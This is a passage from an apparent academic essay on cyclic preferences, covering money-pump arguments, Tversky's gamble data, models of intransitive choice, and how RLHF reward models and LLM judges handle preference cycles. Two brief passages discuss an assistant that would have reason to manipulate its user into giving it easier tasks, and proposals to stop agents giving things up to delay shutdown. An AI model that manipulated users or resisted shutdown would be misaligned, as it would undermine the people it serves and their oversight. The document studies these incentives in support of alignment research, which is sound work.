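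Gustafsson does offer a money-pump argument for completeness. He also replies to policies like Thornley's, saying it is hard to see why it would be irrational for an agent to abandon a plan it does not prefer to keep. But Thornley does not need the policy to be rationally required. The prediction is undermined if a capable agent could follow the policy, and nothing seems to prevent this. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and think the policy also casts doubt on Gustafsson's claim about rationality. His argument assumes that the rational choice depends only on the options still available, and an agent that considers what it has turned down violates this assumption.

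### Utility over whole histories

Shah had raised a different objection in 2018, which applies even if an agent does maximise expected utility. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, as long as the function can assign values to whole histories. The function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent does what it would in fact do, and 0 to all others. A robot that twitches at random then counts as a utility maximiser. So does Mr. S., if the history in which he pays the dean three times has the highest utility, in which case paying the $60 is part of what he wanted and not a loss.

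If we know only that an agent maximises some utility function, we cannot predict anything about what it will do. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the logic of this objection but holds that Shah overlooks a connection between coherence and the pursuit of goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends a weaker claim than the original, that coherence arguments do not prove an AI system will pursue goals but give a reason to expect pressure towards doing so.

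More recently, defenders have based their reply on how developers train AI systems. Much of this training rewards results, such as code that runs or a proof that a computer can check. An agent that spends resources cycling through the same options will tend to score worse, so training should remove such cycles. Utility functions like the twitching robot's are possible, but such training is unlikely to produce them.

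This forecast is plausible, but it now rests mostly on a claim about training rather than on the money pump. A score already ranks results, so an agent that perfectly maximised its score would have no cycles among those results. Critics such as Shah object to deriving goal pursuit from coherence alone, but they do not deny that developers may well build agents that pursue goals. The scope of the forecast also depends on what the training covers, because an agent could be consistent about the results that developers score and still have cycles among options that never affected its score.

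### The cost of being consistent

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether maximising would be worth the effort. They cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara that an agent can compute consistent choices in a reasonable time for some simple kinds of utility function, but that no practical method exists for many others. An agent with one of these harder utility functions can either approximate the best choice and accept some inconsistency, or choose consistently but no longer come close to maximising its original utility function. Neither option is obviously better, and a capable agent with limited computing power might reasonably choose the first.

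This is close to Tversky's defence of shortcuts, but the mathematical result is about computing time and does not imply that the inconsistencies would be cycles. Greater computing power should also let an agent be consistent in more cases, though perhaps never in all.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer that some AI systems not have a single utility function. They imagine an assistant that receives a different task in each context and tries to maximise its total reward across all of them. Such an assistant has a reason to manipulate its user into giving it easier tasks. They suggest giving the assistant complete preferences only among outcomes that involve the same tasks at the same times, with preferential gaps between outcomes that don't. It would then work hard at its current task without trying to influence which task came next. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such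 an assistant at scale.

The suggestion follows Thornley's own 2025 proposal to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they would have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown. Both proposals rely on gaps in an agent's preferences and neither needs cyclic preferences, so the money pump is not an objection to them.

### How strong the pressure is

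If Tversky's subjects did have cyclic preferences, this is evidence that an otherwise capable agent can live with such preferences. The subjects were Harvard students, and when Tversky interviewed them they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. This does not weaken the money pump argument, because a person with cyclic preferences could still lose money to someone who exploited them, even if nobody has done so yet. It does suggest that people face little pressure in ordinary life to get rid of such cycles.

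The stakes in the gambles were small. If a student ignores the difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and otherwise values a gamble at its expected payoff, an extra 25 cents of prize money is worth 8 to 11 cents to the student. Someone who charged the student for each exchange, from e up to a and then back to e, could take at most about 75 cents per round, but would first have to learn which differences the student ignores. Tversky needed a preliminary session to find suitable students, and when he changed the spacing of the gambles, fewer students met his criterion.

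An artificial agent could face much stronger pressure. If a company runs thousands of copies of the same system, anyone who finds a cycle in one copy can try to exploit it in all of them. They can also ask the system the same question far more often than Tversky could ask a student, and a program can make the offers at almost no cost. But this would mainly push developers to remove the cycles that exploiters can find and profit from, so a cycle among options that nobody trades could survive indefinitely.

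People without cyclic preferences can also be exploited. If Regenwetter and colleagues are right, many of Tversky's subjects had transitive rankings that changed from one choice to the next. A student who ranks a above e one week and e above a the next might pay a little to exchange e for a, and then pay again to exchange it back. An agent would need preferences that are stable as well as transitive to avoid losing money this way.

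## Models for choices that cycle

Predicting a person's choices or advising them requires a model, whether or not cycles are irrational, but no utility function reproduces choices that cycle. Tversky's subject 1, a student, is a useful test case. The student's gambles included a (a 7/24 chance of $5.00), c (a 9/24 chance of $4.50) and e (an 11/24 chance of $4.00). In 20 choices per pair, the student took a over c 14 times (.70), c over e 12 times (.60) and e over a 17 times (.85). The mixture model deals with such choices by letting the person's ranking change from one choice to the next. Other models keep a single description of the person and drop a different assumption.

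### One ranking plus error

A modeller can keep one ranking and count every choice that contradicts it as an error. The best ranking is then the one with the fewest errors.

| Ranking, best first | Choices it explains (of 60) | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| e, a, c | 39 | 21 |
| c, e, a | 35 | 25 |
| e, c, a | 31 | 29 |
| a, c, e | 29 | 31 |
| a, e, c | 25 | 35 |
| c, a, e | 21 | 39 |

The best ranking (e, a, c) contradicts only the weakest of the student's three majority choices, c over e. Someone indifferent between c and e would have about a one-in-four chance of choosing c 12 or more times out of 20, so the student may have had no preference for c over e.

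This ranking is plausible only if each pair can have its own error rate. In a single-utility noise model, strong stochastic transitivity (SST) would require the student to choose e over c at least 85 percent of the time, but the student did so only 40 percent of the time.

The result also depends on how one measures fit. In these 60 choices the student took e 25 times, c 18 times and a 17 times. Expected value also ranks them e, c, a.

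With the other two gambles, b and d, included, two rankings tie for the fewest errors, each matching 124 of the 200 choices. One is a, b, c, d, e and the other is e, a, b, c, d, so e is either the worst gamble or the best. An adviser who used the best-fitting ranking to judge what is good for the student would recommend e after looking at three gambles, but wouldn't know whether to recommend it after looking at all five.

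### Measuring the distance from a utility function

The number of errors also measures how far someone is from maximising a utility function. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* traces several such measures, including a 1985 proposal by Houtman and Maks to find the largest part of the data that is consistent with maximisation. If one rules out ties, that part contains 39 of subject 1's 60 choices.

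A simple count of reversals gives one between two nearly equal options the same weight as one between very different options. Economists can use prices to judge how serious a shopper's reversal is. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on basket x in a week when basket y would have cost $9, and $10 on y in another week when x would have cost $7. Each time, the shopper turned down a cheaper basket. If the shopper would always rather have more food, no utility function explains both purchases.

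Sydney Afriat's efficiency index measures how much waste we must allow to remove the contradiction. Suppose we count x as preferred to y only if y would have cost less than 90 percent of what the shopper spent. The $9 basket doesn't meet this condition, so the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.9, which means a waste of 10 percent.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead measure how much a trader could gain. If both sets of prices kept recurring, a trader could buy x for $7 and y for $9 and sell each to the shopper for $10. The trader would make $4 on the shopper's spending of $20, so their money pump index is 20 percent.

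Afriat's index measures only what it takes to break a contradiction at its weakest point, while the money pump index adds up all the losses. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases for which Afriat's index shows no waste but the money pump index is close to 100 percent.

They then applied both measures to two years of supermarket scanner data from 494 households in a Midwestern city, grouping purchases into four-week periods. The purchases of 396 households contained at least one contradiction. Most contradictions were small. The money pump index averaged about 6 percent of food spending, or roughly $13 a month, and waste by Afriat's measure averaged between 2 and 3 percent. Unrecorded coupons could have caused errors in the prices, and in their test no contradiction was too large for such errors to explain. But the test rejects rationality less often than it should, so this is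 weak evidence that the households were maximising anything.

The data also contain little evidence about longer cycles. In 395 of the 396 households, the contradictions included direct reversals between two baskets, such as choosing x over y one week and y over x another, and only the remaining household contradicted itself solely through longer cycles. Most of what the index measures here could therefore be people changing their minds.

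It is also unclear what to compare the 6 percent with. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 contradicted themselves. Real shoppers did so far more often than the simulated ones, so a small index does not mean they fall between random choice and perfect consistency.

In *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) extend the approach with two kinds of money pump that correspond to two kinds of utility maximisation. One practical obstacle is the number of possible cycles, which is about 4 × 10²⁵ for 26 periods. In a comment on the 2011 paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that computing the average or median index is impractical for large data sets.

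An analyst judging someone's welfare can use these indices to estimate how much an inconsistency might cost, but not to identify which choice was the mistake. The shopper with a 20 percent index may really prefer either x or y.

### Describing the options more finely

Perhaps the student made no mistake and the modeller described the options badly. If a offered against c is a different option from a offered against e, we can call them "a, not c" and "a, not e". The student then chose "a, not c" over c, c over e, and e over "a, not e". These choices fit a single ranking, with "a, not c" at the top and "a, not e" at the bottom.

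Describing the options in more detail is sometimes clearly right. The guest who takes the small apple to avoid seeming greedy cares about what is left for others, and a good description of the options should include that. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) retells a harder case discussed by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would make him look like a coward. If staying at home after refusing Rome counts as a different option from staying at home after refusing the mountains, his preferences are transitive.

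The trouble with redescribing options in this way is that it can fit any set of choices. Each of Tversky's five gambles can be described in four ways, depending on the alternative, which makes 20 options. Each option appears in only one of the ten pairs, so giving the chosen option in each pair a utility of 1 and the rejected one a utility of 0 explains any pattern of majority choices. Transitivity then rules out nothing, and we cannot use the student's choices in nine pairs to predict the tenth. Tversky made this objection in 1975, warning that without constraints on redescription "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints" (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin, 2021, *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*).

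Broome replies that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, one may distinguish outcomes as finely as one likes, but a rational person must be indifferent between them unless something justifies a preference. On either version, Maurice's preferences are still irrational if fear of looking like a coward is not a good reason for a preference.

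However, someone has to decide which reasons are good. Broome accepts this and concludes that rationality must forbid some preferences in themselves, as well as require consistency. Mamou disagrees, arguing that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything the person cares about. In his view, deciding whether that description is right requires a separate theory.

James Dreier suggested relying on the person's own concerns instead. We could ask Maurice whether he cares about what he turned down. If he had never noticed his cycle, or had noticed it and did not care, his preferences would be irrational. Baccelli and Mongin think some such test is better than Broome's, since a reason that would justify a choice may not be the person's actual reason. But they doubt that redescription achieves much even when it is accurate. It protects transitivity by ensuring that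 the axiom never applies to the choices that seem to violate it, so the axiom does not help explain them.

Subject 1's choices would probably still form a cycle under both restrictions. Someone who takes gamble a has the same chance of winning the same $5.00 whichever gamble they turned down, so it's hard to see why the rejected gamble should matter. Tversky's students also didn't defend their choices by pointing to what they had rejected.

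Even if we allowed the finer description, it would not help an adviser who has only one gamble to give. In the new ranking, a ranks best if the student turns down c for it and worst if the student turns down e. If all three gambles are available, taking a means turning down both c and e, which is a further option that none of the student's choices involved.

### A number for each pair

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed allowing cycles by replacing the utility function with a function f that assigns a number to each pair of options. A person prefers x to y when f(x,y) is positive. Fishburn's only condition on f is skew symmetry, f(x,y) = −f(y,x), which regret theory's function Ψ also meets. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) explain in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* that ordinary utility is the special case in which f(x,y) = u(x) − u(y).

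For subject 1, one simple choice is f(x,y) = P(x,y) − 1/2, which gives f(a,c) = 0.20, f(c,e) = 0.10 and f(e,a) = 0.35. Each gamble loses to another, so none is an obvious choice when all three are available. But the theory also covers lotteries over the options. It assumes that the value of one lottery against another is the average of f over everything the two might produce. With this second condition, called bilinearity, there is always a lottery that no option beats.

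Suppose a lottery gives the student a, c or e with probabilities pₐ, p_c and pₑ. Its average advantage over each gamble is:

- over a: 0.35pₑ − 0.20p_c
- over c: 0.20pₐ − 0.10pₑ
- over e: 0.10p_c − 0.35pₐ

No gamble beats the lottery if none of these is negative. That requires pₑ ≥ (4/7)p_c, pₐ ≥ pₑ/2 and p_c ≥ 3.5pₐ. Putting the three together gives

p_c ≥ 3.5pₐ ≥ 1.75pₑ ≥ p_c.

The chain begins and ends with p_c, so every inequality must be an equality. The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 2 : 7 : 4, or about .15 for a, .54 for c and .31 for e. In any cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two.

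Gamble c gets the most weight, although it came last in the best-fitting ranking. It loses only to a, and e beats a so strongly that a fairly small chance of e is enough to keep a from beating the lottery.

With more options the arithmetic takes longer, but John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that an unbeaten lottery exists. Finding one is like finding a safe strategy for rock-paper-scissors, where a player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent.

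These weights assume that choice proportions measure strength of preference. If only the direction of each preference counts, the weights are one third each. The weights can also change abruptly. If the student had chosen c over e nine times instead of 12, e would beat both other gambles and the unbeaten lottery would be e for certain.

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, use the unbeaten lottery to answer the money pump. A person who can choose any mixture of the options will pick this lottery, and nobody can then tempt them to exchange it. This works only until someone draws the lottery. If the student gets *a*, they will prefer *e*, and the trades can begin.

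The answer is more convincing when the mixture can serve as a lasting compromise. In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates choose between four ways of dividing a tax budget. A majority prefers A to B by a margin of 40 votes, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10. The unbeaten mixture is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C, and the government can divide the money in those proportions.

A modeller who uses pair functions gives up much predictive power, because five options require ten separate values of f where a utility model needs only four utility differences. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) cites a 1974 result by Wayne Shafer that any complete and continuous preference relation, transitive or not, can be represented by a skew-symmetric function. Skew symmetry therefore rules out very little by itself. The real restrictions come from bilinearity, which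 Tversky's data cannot test because he never offered his students lotteries over the gambles.

Some results in economics also become weaker. If people's preferences fit expected utility theory, lotteries can always be used to divide indivisible objects among them so that nobody envies anybody else and no other division would benefit someone without harming anyone else. Becker and colleagues give an example with three people, one with intransitive preferences, where this is impossible. They prove that there is still always an envy-free division that no alternative improves on for everyone at once.

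Fishburn argues in *Nontransitive Preferences* that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings. On this view, subject 1 has made no mistake that an adviser should correct. But it is unclear what would make the student better off, since a series of swaps, each for a preferred gamble, can lead back to the first gamble. The unbeaten lottery offers limited guidance, because the student is indifferent between it and each of the three gambles.

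### Keeping the comparisons that no third option upsets

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, starts from the opposite assumption, that the person has a true transitive ranking and sometimes chooses against it by mistake. His method keeps a comparison only if no third option conflicts with it. Formally, x ranks at least as high as y in the transitive core if, for every option z,

- whenever the person finds z at least as good as x, they also find z at least as good as y; and
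- whenever the person finds y at least as good as z, they also find x at least as good as z.

Subject 1's choice of a over c fails this test. The student prefers e to a, and so should prefer e to c, but chose c over e more often than not. The other two comparisons fail in the same way, so the core ranks none of the three gambles above another. It also ranks none of the five above another when b and d are included, because each of the student's ten majority choices belongs to a cycle of three.

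Nishimura proves that the core is the only method that meets six conditions, one of which is that the names of the options must not matter. That condition explains why the core keeps none of the preferences in a cycle of three. If we rename a as c, c as e and e as a, the pattern of preferences stays the same. A method that kept one of the three preferences would therefore have to keep them all, and the result would not be transitive. Unlike the core, the best-fitting ranking takes into account that .60 is weaker than .70 and .85, so it avoids this problem.

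The core is more useful when the inconsistency is limited. For subject 6, who departed from the order a, b, c, d, e only by taking e over a, the core keeps b over c over d and leaves a and e unranked. It does even better with the coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar. If this person notices only differences of more than 50 grains, they can tell a cup with 51 grains from a cup with none, but not from a cup with one grain, so the core ranks the cup with none above the cup with one. Nishimura shows that the core recovers the whole ranking if the best and worst options are more than two thresholds apart.

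The core's ranking can depend on what one counts as indifference. Subject 1 chose c over e 12 times out of 20. Suppose we count this as indifference, but still take the subject to prefer e to a and a to c. The core then ranks e above c, because e beats a and a beats c. An adviser following the core would recommend e over c, even though the subject chose c more often.

The core is the most cautious of these methods for judging welfare, and for subject 1 it gives an adviser no basis for recommending one of Tversky's gambles over another. It can still support some advice to people with cyclic preferences. Nishimura proves that, for anyone whose preferences fit regret theory, the core ranks one bet above another if the first pays at least as much in every event and more in some. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, define a similar core for risky options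 that must also satisfy the independence condition of expected utility theory.

All of this assumes that a true ranking exists behind the mistakes. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, avoid that assumption by describing a person with two relations. One contains only the comparisons the person finds obvious, and is transitive but may be incomplete. The other contains the choices they make when they have to pick, and may be intransitive. Subject 1 would surely find it obvious that a 9/24 chance of $5.00 is better than either a or c, and could still choose in a cycle among a, c and e.

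## Learning a reward function from comparisons that cycle

Developers of language models fit something like a utility function to people's choices. They ask raters to choose the better of two answers, turn many such choices into scores, and train the model to write answers that score highly. No set of scores can represent a cycle. A cycle can appear in the data even if every rater's preferences are transitive, because developers pool the choices of many raters.

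### From comparisons to scores

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and has three steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the better one. The rater may be a person or another AI system.
2. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

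For the second step, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as the most common choice. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the model assumes that

P(x,y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

In the model, raters choose each of two answers half the time if the scores are equal. They choose an answer with a one-point advantage 73 percent of the time, and one with a two-point advantage 88 percent of the time. Training makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −ln P(w,l), where P(w,l) is the probability that a rater chooses w over l, w is the answer the rater chose and l is the one they rejected. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged.

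This is a single-utility noise model, so it implies strong stochastic transitivity (SST). It also fixes how strong each preference must be, given the others. If raters choose x over y by two to one and y over z by two to one, the model requires them to choose x over z by four to one. More generally, the logarithms of the odds around any closed chain of comparisons must sum to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly if and only if this holds for every such chain.

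Choices can break this rule without forming a cycle. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers, gives each model a single Bradley-Terry score. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examined 1.8 million of these votes and found that those between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores imply. Near-copies are easy to compare, like Savage's two bicycles. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard.

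### When the majorities form a cycle

Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank the answers x, y and z in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy. As in the Condorcet paradox, the raters as a whole prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, each by two to one.

If raters see every pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. The best fit must predict each answer's total number of wins correctly, since otherwise changing that answer's score would improve the fit. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall, as equal scores predict. The reward model therefore predicts one half for every pair, although the raters favour one answer in each pair by two to one. Its average loss is 0.693, the same as guessing, while a model with a separate probability for each pair could reach 0.637.

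The scores also depend on which pairs the raters see. If nobody compared x with z, the scores would fit the other two pairs perfectly but predict that 80 percent of raters prefer x to z, when only a third do.

A small change in the mix of raters can decide which answer scores highest. If the groups make up 34, 33 and 33 percent of the raters, x wins 50.5 percent of its comparisons, y wins 50 percent and z wins 49.5 percent. Training that only maximised the score would make the language model always answer x, although 66 percent of the raters prefer z to x. If the second group were the slightly larger one, the model would always answer y. The penalty for moving away from the original model makes these changes less abrupt.

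None of the raters in this example has cyclic preferences, so the problem would remain even if Tversky's critics were right about all his subjects. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that RLHF in effect builds a utility function for a "mythical" user who represents everyone. In this example, the mythical user is indifferent among the three answers, unlike any of the real raters.

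Developers usually cannot tell from their data what kind of raters produced a cycle. A mixture of opposite cycles could produce the same majorities, as in Birnbaum's example of a single person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs cannot reveal the hidden types of rater in a mixed group. Developers need rankings of three or more answers to identify those types.

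Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can match every majority preference if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Tversky tested the same condition in individuals rather than groups. They also prove that, with at least three raters whose rankings are partly random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one as the number of answers grows. A cycle among poor answers does little harm if the raters agree on the best one, but Liu and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, there is usually no answer that a majority prefers to each of the others.

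### How often human raters produce cycles

Ordinary training data can seldom be checked directly for cycles, because a typical data set has one preferred and one rejected answer for each prompt, and a single pair cannot form a cycle. Most of the available evidence on cycles in people's preferences therefore comes from other kinds of comparison.

In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 76 people chose between ways of dividing a budget, and 69 made transitive choices in every group of questions. This suggests that one person's choices rarely form a cycle on such questions, but it does not show whether choices pooled across people would.

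Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, analysed pooled human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should sacrifice. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to these choices, equivalent to about 2.6 equally common orderings. People's moral rankings therefore seem to differ too much for a single score for each option to describe them well. This doesn't establish that majority preferences form cycles, because several different orderings can still produce transitive majorities.

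### Cycles in the choices of AI judges

There is more evidence on language models used as judges. Developers use them to rank other models and to label training data because they are much cheaper than people.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare answers from three language models at a time, using instructions from the AlpacaEval test set. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested them on summaries of 30 documents.

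| Task | Judge | Share of cases that violated transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% |
| Following instructions | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% |
| Long answers | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Long answers | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Long answers | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Summaries | Four judges | 0.8–4.1% |

The rates for different tasks are not directly comparable because the studies counted violations differently. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to the 25 percent that coin flips would produce. All these judges are now old, and newer ones may do better, but Gemini-2.5 came out after GPT-4o and had three times its rate.

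One cause of cycles is that judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Xu and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order affected at least one of the three choices on more than 96 percent of the instructions. GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on instructions where the order made no difference, so position cannot be the only cause. It violated transitivity most often when the three models being compared were about equally good.

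When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 language models, but the sizes of the wins did not fit a single scale. This affected rankings of the kind AlpacaEval produces, which order models by how often each one beats a fixed baseline model. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20 percent of the models kept the same position in every ranking. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that the correlation with a human ranking varied from 0.43 to 0.54 across a dozen baselines.

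As a remedy, Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 95.0 to 96.4 percent. A single score therefore usefully summarised judgements that did not quite fit it, as long as it drew on many different comparisons.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher rate, 68 percent for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but uses a different measure. It counts every answer that belongs to a group connected by inconsistent choices, and treats a pair as tied if the judge's choice depended on the order of the two answers. A judge that prefers x to y and finds both tied with z therefore counts as inconsistent. This pattern is closer to the coffee drinker's intransitive indifference than to a cycle of strict preferences. Removing the inconsistent choices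 from a new judge's training data cut its rate on this measure from 64 to 51 percent, but raised its agreement with people by only 0.6 percentage points.

Repairing cycles after the comparisons have been collected also achieves little. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, the cycles were concentrated in a few documents, and a method that removed them outperformed a simple win count for only one of the four judges. Cycles are more useful as a sign that a judge may be unreliable. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimated the reliability of several judges and found a correlation of 0.90 between reliability and freedom from cycles.

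LLM judges can avoid most cycles by scoring answers one at a time. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports negligible intransitivity with this approach and argues that transitivity is generally a sign of a more capable judge. If that is right, many of these cycles are errors that a reward model should not fit.

### Giving each answer more than one number

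A reward model can represent cycles if it takes both answers as input together and predicts the choice directly. But ranking 100 answers this way takes 4,950 comparisons, whereas a Bradley-Terry model needs only 100 scores.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this cost by giving each answer a vector, a short list of numbers, in place of a single score. A skew-symmetric function of two vectors, like those Fishburn used, then gives the log odds between the answers. In the simplest version, each answer has a position on a circle, at angle θ, and the log odds of x over y are

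s(x,y) = λ sin(θ(y) − θ(x)).

If x, y and z are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. With λ = 0.8, each answer beats the next one in the cycle two thirds of the time, as in the example with three groups of raters. With longer vectors, the model can represent any pattern of preferences among a finite set of answers, and it includes the Bradley-Terry model as a special case.

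To test this, Zhang and colleagues constructed data in which the preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring honest answers to truthful ones, truthful answers to helpful ones, and helpful answers to honest ones. Their model predicted all the choices correctly, while Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50 and 63 percent of them. The test shows that the method can learn a cycle, but not whether raters produce cycles.

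On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the method scored 7.4 percentage points higher than Bradley-Terry with a small base model and 1.3 points higher with a larger one. The results were less clear when Zhang and colleagues used the two kinds of reward model to train language models. In all 12 comparisons, an AI judge gave a higher win rate to the language model trained with the vector reward model. But that model's answers were longer every time, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower in 10 of the 12.

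If a model uses only vectors, a cycle can make it hard to represent an answer that beats everything in the cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a Bradley-Terry score to the vectors. It relies on a theorem that any skew-symmetric preference function splits uniquely into a transitive part, which is a difference of scores, and a cyclic part.

For example, the log odds for Tversky's subject 1 were 0.85 for a over c, 0.41 for c over e, and 1.73 for e over a. They add up to about 3, so the cyclic part contributes about 1 to each preference. Subtracting it leaves −0.15, −0.59 and 0.74, which fit a ranking of e first, c second and a last. The cyclic part is larger than any of these differences, so a Bradley-Terry model would miss most of the pattern.

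On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, the combined model did slightly better than either of its parts:

| Reward model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Vectors only, best version | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Score and vectors, best version | 57.6% | 71.0% |

These gains are small. Dropping one of the constraints on the vectors raised the score of a version of the larger model by 0.6 points, so ordinary design choices can matter almost as much as the cyclic part. In most of the test, a reward model has to pick a correct answer from four options, where there is no reason to expect a cycle. The extra numbers may help only because they make the model more flexible.

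### Training towards answers that no rival beats

If there is no single score, developers need another goal for the third step of training. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose training the language model so that no rival's answers are preferred to its own more than half the time. Formally, they look for the policy π, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, that achieves

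max over π of the min over π′ of P(π,π′),

where π′ is any rival policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two language models. For a single prompt, and without a penalty for moving away from the original model, it is the unbeaten lottery described earlier. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits an earlier 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues with the first version of this approach.

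With three equal groups of raters, the solution gives x, y and z each a third of the time. When the groups are 34, 33 and 33 percent, the probabilities become 34 percent for x, 32 percent for y and 34 percent for z. This is a small change, whereas maximising the score would make the model always give x. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that their method better reflects a diverse population. They do not assume that individuals have cyclic preferences, so their case is stronger than one that relies on Tversky's disputed data.

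The method does not always preserve variety, however. Liu and colleagues prove that the solution is a mixture only if no answer beats all the others. If 60 percent of raters prefer x to y and there are no other answers, Nash learning without a penalty always gives x, just as RLHF does. Even when the solution is a mixture, each user receives only one answer. In the example with equal groups, whichever answer a user gets, two thirds of the raters would prefer some other answer.

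To find the equilibrium, the language model has to train against a rival. If the rival always answers x, the model learns to answer z, which loses to y. Munos and colleagues use a rival that blends the current model with the original one. In a test on summaries, an AI judge preferred their best version to an RLHF model 59.8 percent of the time. Other versions did much worse, and one trained only against the original model won 14.8 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show that their method is superior.

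Huang and colleagues later trained a model with nine billion parameters towards such an equilibrium. Its length-corrected win rate was 52.2 percent with their combined reward model and 48.8 percent with Bradley-Terry scores. But they also changed the training schedule, so the cyclic part may not account for the whole gain.

A theoretical argument also favours Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and ask how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. The loss depends on β, which measures how reliably users choose the answer with the higher utility. For large β, Nash learning achieves at least about 2/β of the best possible average, while RLHF can fall to about 1/β or lower. With β = 10, these are roughly a fifth and a tenth. When the trained model must also stay close to the original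 one, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's worst case becomes exponentially worse as β grows. Such cases may be rare in practice, and even Nash learning can lose most of the available utility, because choices between pairs give little information about how strongly each user feels.

### The case for keeping a single score

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the Bradley-Terry model as a deliberately minimal approximation. The model provides a simple training loss, and its scores only have to be useful for the kinds of answer the language model is likely to write. A developer can use it without accepting that human values fit on one scale.

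The evidence so far mostly supports using plain Bradley-Terry scores for everyday purposes. On the larger model that Huang and colleagues tested, these scores did as well as vectors. Cycles in AI judges' choices often indicate that the judges are unreliable, and a model flexible enough to learn the cycles may also learn the judges' mistakes. Transitive choices can be mistaken too. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a Bradley-Terry model can perfectly represent a habit of choosing familiar formats or concise answers, even if the raters would judge differently after paying closer attention.

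The case is weakest for questions where groups of people disagree about values. A single score hides their disagreement, and a Nash mixture turns it into a random choice of answer. Developers could instead fit a separate score for each group, since each of the three groups in the example has a transitive ranking that a score can represent exactly. This would require collecting more from each rater than one choice between two answers.

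## Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

Researchers have tested whether language models' own choices fit a utility function, and the results seem to conflict. Some report that cycles almost disappear in large models and conclude that these models have values, while others find choices that no single ranking explains. Much of the disagreement arises because they used different options, read the answers differently and tested different versions of transitivity.

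### Tversky's gambles

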